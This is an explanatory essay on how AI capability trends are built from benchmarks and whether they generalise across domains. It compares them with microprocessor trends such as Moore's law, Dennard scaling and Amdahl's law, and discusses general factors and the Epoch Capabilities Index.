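# How far AI capability trends generalise across problem domains, and how to tell when a new paradigm is needed

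## What it means for a capability trend to generalise

A *capability trend* is the change over time in the best score that AI systems achieve on a set of tasks. This score usually rises as developers release new systems. Forecasters extend capability trends to estimate what later systems will be able to do. They often also apply a trend from one kind of problem with plentiful data, such as computer programming, to kinds with little data, such as legal advice or household robotics.

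A *problem domain* is a set of tasks that people group together because they think the tasks require the same abilities. A trend generalises from programming to law, for example, if what is true of it in programming is also at least roughly true in law. Separately, a trend may stop because the methods behind it have reached their limits, so that further progress would require a new *paradigm*, a different way of building the technology. To judge whether a trend generalises or whether a new paradigm is needed, one has to know how analysts construct the trends.

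### Building a capability trend

A capability trend starts with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The analyst plots the score of each AI system that has attempted it against the system's release date and fits a curve. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it fitted one such curve. It used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of task that each system could complete with 80% probability, measured by the time a human professional needs for the task. This is a variant of a measure called the *time horizon*. From 32 models, the paper used the ten with "gpt" in their names, expressed each result as a multiple of GPT-4's, counted release dates in days from the earliest, and took the logarithm of the results. It then used ordinary least squares to find the straight line with the smallest total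 squared distance from the points. The data covered February 2019 to November 2025, and the paper extended the line to the end of 2030.

The fitted equation is log y = a + bt, where y is the indexed task length, t is the number of days and b is the slope. This is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so y grows exponentially, doubling every (log 2)/b days.

Every step involves a choice that might change the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on a common scale of capability units, used only models that were the best available at their release. That frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and extending it gave a score of around 4.4 units by October 2028. The paper acknowledges that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend, so it could miss a slowdown, or an acceleration if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.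 Researchers also choose the tasks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes the tasks behind its projections as well-scoped and easy to score, and therefore rather unlike real work. The label on the GPT curve, "AI capabilities", covers much more than the evidence used to draw it.

Most of the systems in such datasets are language models. Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. They then train it further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that turn out well, and further adjustments make such attempts more likely. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.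 Pretraining uses text about almost everything, but reinforcement learning needs tasks whose results a person or a program can score. This is one reason domains might advance at different rates.

### Why benchmarks saturate

A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and usually a maximum score. As systems improve, the best ones solve nearly every solvable task, and the differences between their scores become too small to distinguish from noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. Reaching human performance is not part of the definition, since models above that level may still differ measurably.

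Akhtar and colleagues base their index of saturation on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. They divide the gap by its standard error to get a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²), which lies between 0 and 1. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they compute the error as if a benchmark with n questions had only √n, so 10,000 questions count as 100. If the best model on a benchmark of that size scores 95% and the fifth scores 94%, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 percentage points, R is about 0.31 and the index is 0.91, in the band they label very high. If the fifth model scores 85%, the index falls to about 0.003.

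By this measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often. The ranking of benchmarks is more robust than the count. When the researchers used the full number of questions instead of its square root, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. They found that keeping the test questions private made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

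A curve that flattens near the top of its scale is therefore weak evidence that the systems have stopped improving. A curve can also flatten far below the top. Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when the leading models tie without being near the ceiling, and they note that a stagnated benchmark may begin to separate models again after a change of method. Their index does not distinguish stagnation from flattening near the ceiling, because it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to know how high the scores are and roughly how many of the questions can be answered at all.

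### Level, rate, shape and ranking

"The trend carries over" can refer to at least four things. *Level* is how well systems perform at a given date. *Rate* is how fast the best performance improves. *Shape* is the form of the curve, such as a steady climb or a long flat stretch followed by a jump. *Ranking* is the order of systems by performance. The invented figures below give the percentage of tasks that four systems solve in two domains.

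| System | Released | Programming | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | January 2023 | 40 | 10 |
| Q | January 2024 | 50 | 12 |
| R | January 2025 | 60 | 14 |
| S | January 2026 | 70 | 16 |

The ranking carries over here, and so does the shape, since both columns rise in a straight line. The correlation between the columns is exactly 1. But the level is far lower in route planning, and the rate is a fifth of that in programming. A forecaster who applied the programming rate to route planning would expect systems to solve half of the tasks about three and a half years after January 2026, when at the actual rate it would take 17 years.

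Small changes to the table produce other combinations. If the route-planning scores were 10, 20, 30 and 40, the rate of improvement would carry over from programming but the level still would not. If they were 10, 10, 10 and 40, the average rate over the three years would still match programming, but all the progress would come in one jump. A forecaster who saw only the first three scores would have projected no progress. A fifth system, released alongside S and scoring 65 in programming and 18 in route planning, would reverse the order of the two newest systems without changing the programming trend.

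Comparisons between trends also depend on the units. A percentage point measures different things on different benchmarks, so comparisons of level and rate depend on how the tasks were chosen. A trend's shape depends on the scale, because growth that curves upward on a linear axis may be straight on a logarithmic one. Only the ranking stays the same under every rescaling that keeps higher scores higher.

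A model's level of performance in one field may not carry over to another. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that models predicting when scientific advances would happen scored 0.481 for AI, against 0.286 for medicine, 0.272 for biology, 0.236 for physics and 0.198 for chemistry. When designing open-ended solutions, they did poorly in every field, scoring less than half of the maximum even in biology, their best. So whether level carries over between two fields can depend on the skill tested. Because these results come from one moment, they don't show whether models are improving at the same speed in each field.

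The best-known early comparison of rates of progress across domains is Grace's from 2013, which covered chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports Grace's finding that better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much improvement as better hardware in these areas, mostly in small steps. Grace advised treating the figures as optimistic, partly because problems with good measures are likely to progress faster. The same caution applies to later measurements. If people build benchmarks mainly where success is easy to score, and systems also improve fastest there, the measured domains are a biased sample of all domains.

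The trend for a single skill can have a different shape from the trend for the aggregate it belongs to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once users prompted models to work step by step, while overall performance was rising steadily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) notes that a language model's error in predicting text may fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, but scores on particular tasks are often less smooth, and nobody has a good account of what a given prediction error implies for those scores.

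### Where a domain begins and ends

Asking whether a trend generalises across domains assumes that the domains have already been defined, but a list of tasks does not determine where one domain ends and another begins. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) draws on a distinction between evaluating a system on a task, such as a particular image recognition test, and evaluating an ability, such as perception in general, and notes that there is no sharp line between the two. It proposes a hierarchy with tasks at the bottom, abilities or sub-fields in the middle and general intelligence at the top. The right level to use depends on the purpose. A customer service job requires both language and perception, but if one system is impressive at language and another at perception, that does not mean anyone can combine them into a system that does the job.

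The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, every emerald examined before a certain date is green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before that date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is therefore both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but the first predicts that an emerald first examined after the date will be green, and the second that it will be blue.

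Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the argument to AI tests. Suppose a model passes a benchmark of legal questions, each of which comes with the relevant legal text. Its success fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions with the text supplied". The two descriptions predict the same results on the benchmark but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law. Withholding the text would help show which description is right, but adding a thousand more questions of the same kind would not, because both descriptions predict success on those too.

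One common reply to Goodman is that "grue" artificially combines two colours, and that we should project natural descriptions instead. Goodman answered that "green" would seem the artificial combination to a speaker who had grown up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen". The reply doesn't help with the benchmark anyway, because the narrower description there is ordinary and, if anything, more literal. Goodman's own criterion was *entrenchment*, a description's record of success in past predictions. "Good at legal reasoning" has such a record, but it comes from predictions about people. A law student who can analyse a statute on the page, for example, can usually learn to look one up. Whether the same abilities go together in a language model is an empirical question. Reynolds cites a case in which a related inference failed. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of invented content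 because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found invented content in responses to more than 17% of queries.

Generalising a capability trend can mean extending it to later dates as well as to other kinds of task. An exponential curve and a curve that is about to level off can pass through the same early scores, so those scores alone are not enough to tell which curve the trend will follow.

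### What counts as a paradigm

In AI, a paradigm is a shared way of building the technology, with its own methods, resources and measures of progress. The word comes from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he thought a paradigm supplies the puzzles that scientists work on in normal periods. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi extended the idea to engineering with the "technological paradigm", an accepted pattern for solving selected technical problems. Such a paradigm grows out of both technical and economic forces, according to the STEPS Centre's summary in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*. Dosi's sense is the closer one here because it concerns how people improve a product and what they spend doing so.

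Whether pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning count as one paradigm or several is a matter of convention. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning as past paradigms, and counts everything from the deep neural networks of about 2010 to current language models as a single successor. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, give the arrival of reasoning models as an example of a paradigm shift.

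Two people can disagree about whether progress required a new paradigm simply because they draw the boundaries between paradigms differently. If scores stop improving with more pretraining but rise again once developers add reinforcement learning, someone who treats the two methods as separate paradigms will say that progress needed a new one, while someone who groups them together will say that the old one continued. A claim that "the current paradigm" will or will not suffice is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which methods that paradigm includes. Waiting to draw the boundaries in hindsight doesn't help forecasters much, since, as Jensen and colleagues observe, the successor to a dominant paradigm is often obvious only in retrospect.

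### How the question arose in AI forecasting

In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Chess had one agreed rating scale and decades of data, and the forecast covered only chess. Forecasting progress across domains is harder. Researchers commonly held that the sub-fields of AI were advancing rapidly while integrated, generally intelligent systems were not, and Brundage remarked in 2015 that it was not obvious how to model the relation between the two.

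For a research agenda on forecasting AI progress, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to propose questions and methods; 15 replied, and 12 of those rated the resulting list from 1 to 5. The list included "Why is progress faster in some metrics than others?", which received 3.4 for importance, below the average of 3.83. The top-rated question, at 4.62, was how best to validate forecasts of AI progress. Extrapolation received 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility, though only six people rated it. The agenda describes extrapolation as the simplest forecasting technique and still one of the most valuable, and says the difficulty is finding an indicator that has enough data and also reflects something decision makers care about. It adds that extrapolation had worked for other technologies but that there was "no evidence that this applies to AI".

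The agenda raises questions about new paradigms, including how to model discontinuous progress and what milestones might come before it. Another is whether fully solving meta-learning (getting systems to learn how to learn) and combining the solution with specialised deep-learning systems would be enough for some form of radically transformative AI.

Forecasters now have far more data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, considers it a strength that trends in computing power, benchmark saturation and task length can corroborate or challenge one another. But their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because growth in computing power helps drive the other two. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accepts that extending a steady line by a year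 or two often works, but objects that people usually want to know which height on the line corresponds to which real-world outcome, which the line alone doesn't show. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters also need to reason from the difficulty of the tasks themselves, including how much training data a domain offers and how costly it is to obtain reward signals there. Those who defend extrapolation point to its record in neighbouring technologies. Both the 2020 agenda and the 2026 review give the example of Moore's law, the long and regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

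## Why the microprocessor trend was easier to project

A microprocessor is a computer's central calculating unit, built on a single silicon chip. Its transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, are wired into *gates* that carry out simple logical operations. For about thirty years, chip makers could predict how much faster the gates would become, and almost every program ran faster as a result. Engineers also understood in advance some of the reasons this would end. Microprocessors are therefore a natural comparison for AI, although chip forecasters also made serious mistakes.

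### Moore's law

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, the head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many components a chip should hold to minimise the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but it also makes a fatal defect more likely, so at any given time some number is cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year. Extending this trend by ten years gave 65,000 components in 1975, though it rested on only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. This growth in components per chip is called "Moore's law". It is a regularity of manufacturing and cost, and how fast programs run cannot be inferred from it alone.

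Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the trend into factors. The number of components per chip had doubled every year since 1959, a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, which left less of the surface unused. Moore saw no reason for chip size or line width to improve more slowly. But the best designs already packed components almost as tightly as possible, so better design could add a factor of four at most. At their past rates, chip size and line width alone would double the count about every 1.7 years. Moore suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

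Moore predicted this slowdown because he knew which factors made up the trend and roughly how much more each could contribute. Simply extending the curve would have missed it. His revised forecast held up well. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a joint forecast by the world's chip industry, gives the historical rate as a doubling every 1.5 to 2 years.

### Dennard scaling

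Extra components are useful only if the chip can run them without overheating. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage V, by the same factor k. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints their results, which follow in four steps:

1. The current I and the capacitance C (the charge stored per volt) also fall by a factor of k.
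2. The delay of a gate is proportional to VC/I. The top of this fraction falls by k² and the bottom by k, so the delay falls by k.
3. The power that each gate draws is proportional to VI, so it falls by k².
4. The area of each gate also falls by k², so k² times as many fit into the same space. Power per unit of area stays constant.

In practice k was about 1.4 per generation of chips, so each generation put about twice as many gates in the same area, each switching 1.4 times as fast, with no increase in power. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without this scaling, because chips with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

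Faster gates sped up almost every program at once, because a program is a series of instructions and each instruction takes a certain number of ticks of the processor's clock. If the gates switch 1.4 times as fast, the clock can tick 1.4 times as fast, and every instruction finishes sooner, whether it belongs to a spreadsheet or a weather model. Programmers did not need to change anything. A forecaster could measure the speedup on a few programs and expect a similar rate of improvement on most others. The National Research Council reports that performance on SPEC, a standard set of test programs, grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years. That compounds to more than 650-fold.

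Dennard scaling accounts for only part of this growth. Designers also divided the work of each instruction into smaller steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 standard gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. The clock therefore sped up more than the gates did, and power consumption rose with it. Designers also had processors execute several instructions at once, but doubling the number of transistors for this purpose raised performance by only about 50%. The council calculates that, setting aside improvements in manufacturing, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 and used 23 times as much power. Some of the sources of this growth could not last, even though the performance curve looked smooth.

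### Where faster chips did not help

Some tasks gained much less than others from faster processors, because a processor often has to wait for data from main memory, which is on separate chips. These chips gained capacity quickly, but the delay in fetching an item from them fell much more slowly than the processor's cycle time. If a program spends 50 seconds calculating and 50 seconds waiting for memory, a processor ten times as fast only cuts the total from 100 seconds to 55. Memory cells also did not fully follow Dennard's rules, which reduce capacitance with every shrink. According to the ITRS, a cell became unreliable if its capacitance dropped below about 25 to 35 femtofarads.

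Hard disks lagged for the simpler reason that they depend on a spinning disk and a moving arm, so their speed improved far less than their other properties, as the Computer History Museum's *2015* notes. Moore had expected such unevenness from the start. In 1965 he predicted that integration would change circuits for continuous signals, such as radio amplifiers, less than digital ones, because many continuous-signal circuits need parts that store energy in a volume and cannot simply shrink.

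The largest exception appeared in the mid-2000s, when raising clock speeds further would have produced too much heat. Chip makers began putting several processors, called *cores*, on each chip instead. Across Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power use rose in proportion to performance^1.73. By that rule, a core with half the performance uses about 30% of the power, so two such cores match the original's total output with about 60% of its power. But a program benefits from the second core only if its work can be divided.

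*Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Amdahl argued that even if programmers halved that share, the sequential part would limit the whole computation to a few times its original speed, however many processors shared the rest.

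The modern version is called Amdahl's law. If a share P of a program's running time can be divided among N cores, and the rest cannot, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

A program that is 90% parallel runs only 6.4 times as fast on 16 cores. The sequential part still takes 0.1 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.9/16, or about 0.056, for a total of about 0.156. As the number of cores N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P), where P is the parallel fraction. The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Moore's Law* gives this ceiling.

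| Share of the program that can run in parallel | Speedup on 16 cores | Speedup with unlimited cores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 13.9 | 100 |

A single core 16 times as fast would have given every row a speedup of 16. These figures apply to a problem of fixed size. People with more cores often take on larger problems, where a greater share of the work can run in parallel, so the gains are larger.

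The number of transistors per chip kept growing after the mid-2000s, but it became a much poorer guide to the speed of a given program. Engineers could still estimate which programs would run faster on a new chip, because they could measure, before the chip existed, how much of each program could run in parallel.

### Limits that engineers could calculate

The heat problem followed from a property of transistors that engineers could calculate. A transistor switches on when its control voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through, because the electrons vary in energy and a few always have enough to get across. This *leakage* grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold by 100 millivolts, according to the National Research Council. Dennard's rules require the threshold to fall with the other voltages. Three generations of scaling at k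 = 1.4 lower it from the historical value of about 800 millivolts to about 290, which increases leakage more than 100,000-fold.

For a long time leakage was so small that even increases like this did not matter. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, it had begun to affect total power, and designers almost stopped lowering the threshold. They then had to lower the supply voltage more slowly too, because a gate's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. With voltage fixed, the energy needed to switch a gate falls only by k per generation instead of k³. Twice as many gates switching 1.4 times as often would therefore draw about twice as much power in the same area, so designers limited increases in clock speed.

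Chip makers had already changed technology once because of power. In the early 1980s, when 7 watts was a lot of power for a chip, they began to replace circuits that drew power constantly with CMOS circuits, which draw it almost only while switching. This cut the power needed for a computation by a factor of more than 30. An alternative was also available before the next power crisis. Researchers had argued for chips with several processors since the mid-1990s, but few people listened while single processors were still improving by more than 50% a year.

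The industry recorded its expected problems in shared roadmaps. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from five regions listed the line widths, voltages and other values that chip makers would have to achieve in each period up to 2016. They marked a value in white if manufacturers already knew how to achieve it and were refining the method, in yellow if a solution was known, and in red if no known solution could be manufactured. The contributors called the red area the "Red Brick Wall". In the 1999 edition, they warned that it could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they said this could happen as early as 2003.

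Red could mean either of two things, as the ITRS explains, and readers could not tell which from the colour alone. The industry might be confident of reaching a value eventually but not trust any method proposed so far. Or it might expect never to reach the value, because progress would end or another solution would make the value irrelevant.

The roadmap was less successful at predicting which trends would stop. The expected wall was at dimensions of about 100 nanometres, but the industry had passed below that by 2006, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. Clock speed was projected to rise from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 to 6.7 in 2007 and 28.8 in 2016, but processors had reached only 4 gigahertz, according to Hennessy (2020). The roadmap's experts had listed leakage among their main challenges, and they had also assumed that the most powerful chips could draw 288 watts by 2016,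 more than twice the 130 watts that the National Research Council later described as the limit for air cooling. According to slides presenting the council's report, National Research Council (2011), single-processor performance plateaued in about 2004, and even experts found it hard to stop assuming exponential growth.

### The predicted end of optical lithography

Even a limit derived from physics can be wrong if it relies on mistaken engineering assumptions. Chip makers print circuits by *optical lithography*, shining light through a patterned mask and using a lens to focus the image onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces how experts predicted the end of this method from 1977 onward while it continued to improve.

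The experts used a standard formula from optics:

smallest line = c × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and c depends on the optics, the coating and the manufacturing process. In 1977 experts took c to be about 1 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. They thought it would be difficult to use light with a wavelength below about 0.24 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). These values give a minimum line width of 1.44 micrometres. To make narrower lines, the industry would need X-rays or beams of electrons, which have much shorter wavelengths.

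The limit on the aperture seemed well founded. A larger lens prints finer lines, but it also reduces the depth of focus, which is how far the silicon can be from its ideal position before the image blurs. Depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Chip makers wanted a depth of focus at least three times the width of the smallest line, which, with c = 1, requires an aperture of at most about 0.167. The mirror-based machines then in use could hardly exceed that figure either.

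The formulas were correct, but the values experts put into them became outdated. Manufacturers switched to machines with refractive lenses, which can have larger apertures, and Nikon and Canon greatly improved them. Chip makers learned to position the silicon so precisely that they could accept a depth of focus equal to the line width. That allowed an aperture of 0.5 and reduced the limit to 0.48 micrometres. Better coatings and process control then reduced c to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research settings. With c at 0.5, the limit becomes 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original prediction.

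When Henderson was writing, experts put the new limit of optical lithography at about 0.20 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. SemiWiki, a trade site, reports that optical methods later reached the generation labelled 14 nanometres, or 0.014 micrometres, though such labels understate the real line widths. IBM alone had invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography. Pease concludes from the failure of the X-ray and electron-beam programmes that a new technology must be about ten times better to displace an established one. The first X-ray machines aimed at lines of 1 to 1.5 micrometres, but by 1994 they had to come close to 0.1 to be worth buying.

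Henderson adds that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If companies had abandoned lenses and invested in X-rays instead, optical lithography might have stopped improving when predicted, and historians could have attributed this to the wavelength of light. So when a technology stops improving at its predicted limit, that doesn't prove the limit was real.

The leakage limit was firmer than the lithography limit because it depends mainly on temperature and physical constants, while the lithography limit depended on lenses, coatings and customers' habits. Cooling the chip would reduce leakage, but for most computers it would cost more than it was worth. Claims that a whole approach was exhausted also came very early in computing. Amdahl opened his 1967 paper by noting that people had been saying for more than a decade that the single computer had reached its limits. Single processors went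 on improving rapidly for almost four more decades.

### Chips and AI compared

Five properties made the microprocessor trend easier to project than AI capability trends. Some are differences in kind, which better data would not remove, and others are differences of degree.

| Property | Microprocessors | AI systems | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Components, volts, seconds | Scores on chosen tasks | Kind for component counts, degree for program speed |
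| Route from cause to task | Largely known | Partly known | Degree |
| Gains across tasks | Nearly even until the mid-2000s | Uneven | Degree |
| Limits | Some calculable from physics | None agreed | Kind, at present |
| Measure and design target | Meeting the target produces the thing measured | Training can raise the score more than the ability | Degree |

**Unit of measurement.** Two laboratories that count the transistors on a chip should get the same answer. An AI score depends on the choice of tasks, and combining benchmarks into an index requires constructing a scale. But customers bought processors for their speed, which analysts measured with SPEC, and SPEC is also a chosen set of programs. The National Research Council had to estimate scores for older processors by converting results from earlier versions of the test. SPEC still had the advantage of measuring time, because halving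 the running time means the same thing for any program, while the meaning of a ten-point gain varies between benchmarks. AI's time horizon is also measured in hours, but they are hours of human work, not running time.

Engineers could work out how a lower voltage and a smaller transistor would affect gate delay, clock speed and running time. For language models, the known relationship is between computing power and the error in predicting text, and it does not extend to particular tasks such as writing a legal memo. Knowledge of chips was also incomplete. The rule that twice the transistors gave about 50% more performance was an observation, but designers used it anyway. Moore did not need a full theory for his 1975 forecast either; he needed only to divide the trend into factors and judge each one. AI forecasters can attempt something similar by separating growth in computing power from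 improvements in algorithms.

A faster clock helped nearly all programs, while a change in AI training may help programming a great deal and household robotics very little. This is a difference of degree, because memory delays and sequential code made chip gains uneven too, and AI scores in different domains do tend to rise together to some extent. Chip engineers could also measure what held a program back, such as the share of it that could not run in parallel, and use Amdahl's law to convert that share into an expected gain. The more serious problem for forecasters is that AI has no such formula, although the supply of training data and the ease of scoring answers are plausible equivalents of the limits that chip engineers measured.

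No equation gives the best performance an AI training method could reach on legal work. Shortages of electricity, chips or text may restrict what developers can spend on training, but knowing the spending limit isn't enough to predict how capable the resulting system will be. For now, this is a difference in kind from microprocessors, although a theory of learning could one day change it. The difference matters less in practice than it seems, because lithography experts had an equation and were still wrong about the technology's limits for more than fifteen years.

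**Measure and design target.** Moore's law was a target as well as a measurement. The ITRS identified what the industry had to develop to stay on it, and this shared planning probably helped keep the trend regular. But a company that succeeded in doubling its transistor count did have twice as many transistors. An AI developer that trains a model on tasks resembling a benchmark can raise its score without improving the wider ability to the same extent. Processor designers could similarly tune their products to SPEC, because they knew the test programs in advance. Tuning is a bigger problem for AI because training can fit a model closely to one kind of test, whereas a faster clock also sped up programs the designers had never seen.

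## Do scores in different domains rise together?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, somewhat as a faster processor clock sped up nearly every program, though AI systems have no equivalent of the clock. A single number per model reproduces much of this pattern. Whether a forecaster can rely on that number in a new domain depends on why the scores move together.

### Finding a shared dimension in a table of scores

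The invented table below gives the scores of four models on three benchmarks.

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 75 |

A *correlation* measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Programming has a correlation of 0.8 with both mathematics and law, while mathematics and law have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, and proposed a single "general intelligence", or *g*, to explain it.

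*Principal component analysis* summarises such a table with a few weighted sums of its columns, after rescaling every column to the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, measured as variance. Here it accounts for 78% of the total and has weights of 0.64 for programming and 0.54 for both mathematics and law, so it measures how good a model is overall. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, another 20% of the total. Its weights are 0.71 for mathematics, −0.71 for law and zero for programming, so it measures how far a model leans towards mathematics and away from law. Model C, the best at law and second worst at mathematics, is at the law end.

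When there are few models, the first component can look large by chance. Analysts therefore use *parallel analysis*, which keeps only the components that are larger than those usually found in random tables of the same size.

*Factor analysis* assumes that each score is a hidden quantity, the *factor*, multiplied by the benchmark's *loading*, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. If one factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. One factor cannot produce the table above, because programming would need a loading of about 1.26. A loading here is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor, so it cannot exceed 1, and the analyst would have to add a second factor. When one factor accounts for most of the variation across many benchmarks, researchers call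 it a *general factor*. The percentage reported for a factor is usually its share of *common variance*, the variation that benchmarks have in common, while the percentage for a principal component is its share of all the variance, including noise, so the two are not directly comparable.

Rescaling the columns of scores also removes any difference in how fast they improve. A strong general factor is therefore evidence that models which rank high in one domain tend to rank high in others, but not that scores improve at the same rate across domains.

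### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single number for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the model behind it. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and scores climb quickly from near zero to near 100% as capability increases.

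The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers set it by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

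On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, it would give them 6% and 33%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 10 points on WinoGrande and 27 on the harder benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, the current index covers 41 benchmarks and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI also publishes versions that use only mathematics or only software engineering benchmarks. In *Domain-specific ECI*, it warns against using these versions to compare long-term progress between the two fields, because the method scales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

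The ECI method would assign one number to each model whatever the data looked like, so the ECI's existence is not evidence of a general factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, but assumes one does for simplicity. The evidence is how well the numbers reproduce the benchmark scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average, although the researchers used those same scores to fit the statistical model.

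### How closely benchmark scores move together

A simpler test is to rank the models on each benchmark and correlate the ranks. Epoch AI did this for a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common (it gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17). The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a programming benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another programming benchmark.

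Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger general factor among 591 models than psychologists usually find among people. By one standard measure, its strength was 0.94, compared with the mid to high 0.80s for human intelligence. They suggest two reasons for the difference that have little to do with the nature of machine ability. Models do not get tired or lose concentration, so their scores contain less noise, and the benchmarks were more alike than the tests in a typical set for people. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what the factor measures "achievement", because good scores may reflect what a model has learned more than an ability to handle new problems.

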